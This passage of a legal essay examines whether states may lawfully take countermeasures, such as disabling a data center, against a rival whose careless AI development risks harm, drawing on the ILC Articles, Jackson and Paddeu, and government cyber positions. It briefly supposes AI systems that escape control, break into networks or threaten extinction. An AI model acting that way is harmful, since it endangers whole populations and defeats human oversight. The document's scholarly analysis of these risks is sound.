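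This is a strong argument about extinction, but it cannot establish the underlying rule. States have expressly prohibited genocide, whereas State B still has to show that the no-harm rule covers AI. Governments declared climate change "a common concern of humankind" in the climate treaties. Speeches and recommendations describe AI risk in similar terms, but no comparable treaty makes it a shared legal concern.

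The most sensible view is that the harm at risk determines which states are owed the duty. The fumes from the Trail smelter concerned only Canada and the United States, and it would be odd to let Brazil sue over them. But the same duty concerns every state when the harm is global. On this view, only State B could complain about the intrusion into its clinics, but any state could complain if State A carelessly let its company build a system that threatened the whole world. No court has said this about AI. The ICJ was discussing greenhouse gases when it called the duty to prevent cross-border harm an obligation *erga omnes*.

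### Everyone injured, or nobody specially affected

State B would still prefer to be an injured state, since an injured state's right to take countermeasures is clear. Extinction risk complicates its claim to that status. Suppose one AI system would kill ten million people in State B and nobody elsewhere if it escaped, while another would kill everyone in every country. Carelessness with the first system sets State B apart from other states, but carelessness with the second does not, even though it exposes State B to a much greater loss.

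State A would say that the second system therefore specially affects no one. The wording supports this, because the test compares one state with the rest, and no state stands out when all of them face the same danger. The International Law Commission also accepted that all states may have a legal interest in a breach that does not individually or specially affect any of them. If State A is right, State B would have only the claims in Article 48.

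State B can avoid comparing its danger with that of other states by arguing that State A owed it an individual duty not to cause deaths in its territory. An armed robber who threatens everyone in a bank wrongs each customer, and no customer has to prove that he was in more danger than the others. Article 46 covers cases where one act injures several states. The Commission also says that Articles 42 and 48 are not mutually exclusive, so breaching a duty owed to the whole world can still injure particular states.

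If a catastrophe killed a million people in State B, State B should succeed in arguing that it was injured, even if its neighbours lost as many. While State A is still training the AI, however, State B has only been exposed to a risk. It would have to persuade a court that carelessness is a breach even before it causes harm, and that State A owed State B individually a duty to take care. A court that accepted the first point because the danger was global might reject the second for the same reason, and hold that State A owed the duty to all states together.

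State B might instead look for facts that distinguish it from other states. For example, State A's company might run copies of the system on servers in State B, or the system might already have broken into State B's networks. These facts could make State B specially affected by the risk of further intrusions. They do little to show that it is specially affected by the risk of extinction, because every state would suffer the same fate, even if one lost its power grid a day before the others. Climate change is an easier case, because rising seas threaten low-lying islands long before they threaten countries on higher ground.

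The war in Ukraine has prompted a more inventive argument. Jackson and Paddeu note a December 2023 press report that the United States favoured countermeasures by states "specially affected" by Russia's aggression, and counted among them the allies that had paid for Ukraine's defence and kept its economy running. They observe that this would make the allies injured states and avoid the dispute over Article 54, but they do not say whether they find it convincing. State B could similarly argue that it was specially affected because it had spent billions protecting its hospitals and power stations from State A's AI.

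If spending on defences gave a state the right to take countermeasures, any rich government could buy that right. Ukraine's allies spent money helping the direct victim of an invasion that had already happened, whereas State B would be spending on defences against a danger it expects. That spending would show how seriously State B takes the danger, but not that State A has wronged it more than it has wronged other states.

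### A rival that fears only defeat

The state most likely to sabotage State A's program may fear domination rather than extinction. Suppose State B, State A's main rival, expects State A's engineers to keep control of their system but fears that State A will use it to dominate everyone else. That threat affects State B specially, in the ordinary sense of the words, because State B has more to lose than a small neutral country does if State A wins the race.

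But the test in Article 42 is how the breach affects State B. If State A's only breach is poor supervision, that breach does not cause the loss of strategic position, because careful supervision would not have prevented it.

State B might then adopt the safety argument without believing it. If the duty of care is owed to everyone, State B could make a claim under Article 48 whatever its motives, just as The Gambia did not have to prove that its motives were pure. Motives matter more for countermeasures, because their purpose must be to make State A comply. State A could test State B's motives by inviting outside inspectors and accepting every safeguard that State B had demanded. If State B still kept the data center offline, it would be hard to believe that its aim had been safety.

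Under an AI treaty modelled on arms control agreements, State B's real fear, that of defeat, would be a legitimate part of its legal complaint. Parties to such agreements accept limits partly because they fear each other's strength, so a party overtaken by a cheating rival has suffered what the agreement was meant to prevent.

### The question that Article 54 leaves open

If State B is not an injured state, its right to take countermeasures depends on Article 54, which preserves the right of states entitled to make claims under Article 48 to take "lawful measures" to end a breach and secure reparation for the victims. The article leaves open whether these measures include countermeasures. Some scholars argue that they do, because a valid countermeasure is not wrongful. This argument is circular because it assumes that an uninjured state can take a valid countermeasure, which is the point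 in dispute.

The Commission was deliberately vague. In 2000 it considered a draft that would have let uninjured states take countermeasures, and governments discussed it in the General Assembly's legal committee. By Jackson and Paddeu's count, six states spoke in favour, thirteen were against and ten were cautious. The supporters were the five Nordic countries and Mongolia, which said that as a small state it wanted the option of collective action. China, Russia, Brazil, Japan and Israel were among the opponents. The Commission dropped the draft and concluded in 2001 that uninjured states had "no clearly recognized entitlement" to take countermeasures.

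States have often acted together against alleged violators since then. Jackson and Paddeu mention measures against Zimbabwe, Belarus, Libya, Syria, Venezuela, Myanmar and especially Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many governments that Russia had not attacked froze its assets, restricted trade and closed their airspace to its aircraft. Some also considered confiscating about $300 billion in Russian state assets and giving the money to Ukraine, and acknowledged that this would need a legal excuse.

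Several scholars think that practice of this kind has created a right for uninjured states to take countermeasures. Jackson and Paddeu are more doubtful, partly because many of the measures may have been lawful anyway. It is disputed whether freezing a state's assets breaches international law, and trade treaties contain exceptions for national security. Most of the practice is also Western. Governments that impose sanctions rarely describe them as countermeasures, so it is hard to show that they believe they are exercising such a right. The United States and the United Kingdom impose sanctions regularly, but by early 2024 neither had clearly endorsed the right. Jackson and Paddeu conclude that the law is uncertain.

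Even if the measures against Russia did establish a right, it would not easily extend to AI sabotage. Russia openly invaded its neighbour, and 141 states condemned the invasion in the General Assembly within days. The responses were mostly economic. They would be a much more useful precedent for freezing State A's assets after an obvious catastrophe than for disabling a data center because another government thinks State A's regulators are careless.

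### What governments have said about collective action in cyberspace

Chen, Coco and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, a joint report by Chinese and European experts, found that only ten of 33 published government positions on cyber operations mentioned countermeasures by uninjured states. Those statements cover two situations. In one, a state responds because the wrongdoer has breached an obligation owed to everyone. In the other, an injured state asks a more capable state to act for it, whatever kind of obligation the wrongdoer has breached.

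| Government | Position |
|---|---|
| Estonia (2019) | States that are not directly injured may take countermeasures in support of the victim |
| France (2019) | Only the victim may take countermeasures |
| New Zealand (2020) | Open to the idea that a victim may ask others for help in limited circumstances |
| Canada (2022) | Not enough state practice or legal conviction so far, though states may assist a victim that asks |
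| Poland (2022) | Permitted in the general interest, in particular against breaches of peremptory norms |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Permitted for breaches of obligations *erga omnes*, or when the victim asks |
| Denmark (2023) | Not fully settled |
| Ireland (2023) | Permitted in limited circumstances, in particular against breaches of peremptory norms |

The United Kingdom said in 2022 that states could consider how the law might accommodate a victim state's call for help. Austria accepted countermeasures for breaches of obligations *erga omnes* in 2024. Opinion may be moving in State B's favour, notably in Poland, which opposed the Commission's draft in 2000.

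The supportive statements offer State B only limited support. Poland and Ireland emphasise peremptory norms, which are rules so fundamental that states cannot agree to set them aside, such as the bans on aggression and genocide. Few lawyers would count a duty to supervise AI companies among these norms. Costa Rica's wording is broader, but State B would still need to show that the duty is owed to all states.

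The Chinese and European experts disagreed about several aspects of countermeasures, including whether they are already permissible in cyberspace, but they agreed about whether uninjured states may take them. Chen and colleagues considered it "sounder to assume" that these states may not, in cyberspace or elsewhere. That fairly describes the law in 2024, and the few contrary statements do not yet amount to a general practice.

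### Acting on behalf of an injured state

State B may have an ally with a better claim. Suppose the escaped system wrecks hospitals in State D, a small country that cannot mount a cyber operation. State D is clearly injured, and it asks State B to disable the data center.

Jackson and Paddeu call this a proxy countermeasure and find no basis for it in existing law. They reject an analogy with collective self-defence, under which a state may use force to help another that has suffered an armed attack. If State B carries out the operation itself, it needs its own excuse, and State D's injury does not provide one. The same is true if the two states coordinate separate operations.

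State B could lend State D a cyber unit instead. Under Article 6 of the ILC Articles, the unit's conduct would count as State D's alone if the unit exercised State D's governmental authority and worked under its exclusive direction and control. State D could then rely on its own right to take countermeasures. Jackson and Paddeu point out that governments rarely give up all control over military units they lend. They also wonder whether a target would accept that a powerful state bore no responsibility for its specialists' actions. If State B's officers chose the target and wrote the code while an official in State D only gave formal approval, State A would have good reason to object to treating the operation as State D's alone.

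The law is less clear on whether State B may help State D conduct its own operation. Jackson and Paddeu think such assistance is plausibly lawful, though they see objections of principle. Chen and colleagues warn that an assisting state may share responsibility if the operation turns out to be unlawful. State B's safest contributions would be to repair the hospitals and give State D the evidence it needs to make its own demand.

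### The enforcement gap and the risk of abuse

The case for letting any state take countermeasures is unusually strong for extinction risk. If a danger threatens everyone equally and no state counts as specially affected, perhaps no state can take countermeasures, even though the obligation is as important as any. Small countries also have reason to want collective enforcement, because a powerful wrongdoer can often ignore them. In the debates on the Articles, Argentina's delegate argued that without countermeasures the injured state might become the main victim of a system with no central enforcement.

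The other remedies are slow or weak. Any state could bring a claim under Article 48, but the ICJ can hear it only if State A has accepted the court's jurisdiction. The UN Security Council could order State A to stop, but any permanent member could veto the order, and the leading AI powers, the United States and China, are permanent members.

The danger that states would abuse countermeasures is just as real. When the Commission was drafting its rules, Brazil objected that recognising countermeasures "meant denying the equality of States". James Crawford, who completed the Articles, associated collective countermeasures in particular with a history of "power politics and gunboat diplomacy".

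AI sabotage would probably repeat this pattern, because most of the few states able to carry it out compete in AI. They would have the strongest motive to find that a rival had been careless. Smaller countries would gain little from a power they could not use, and when others used it, they might lose the cloud services they depend on.

If fifty states each imposed a modest measure on State A, the combined effect could be far out of proportion to the breach, even if each measure looked reasonable by itself. The Commission foresaw this problem. Its 2000 draft required uninjured states to cooperate with one another and, if there was an injured state, to act only at its request. In a 2005 resolution on obligations *erga omnes*, the Institute of International Law proposed another limit, accepting non-forcible countermeasures by all states only after a widely acknowledged grave breach.

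Conditions like these would be a reasonable way to close the gap for AI. Governments could require an independent body to find a grave breach, agree on the measures together, and start with economic pressure. This would rule out most of what MAIM envisages, since a state acting alone and in secret on its own intelligence would meet none of the conditions. It would also take time, which might be a serious drawback if the danger were close. But if a state can't persuade any other government that humanity is in danger, it should doubt its own assessment before sabotaging a rival on humanity's behalf.
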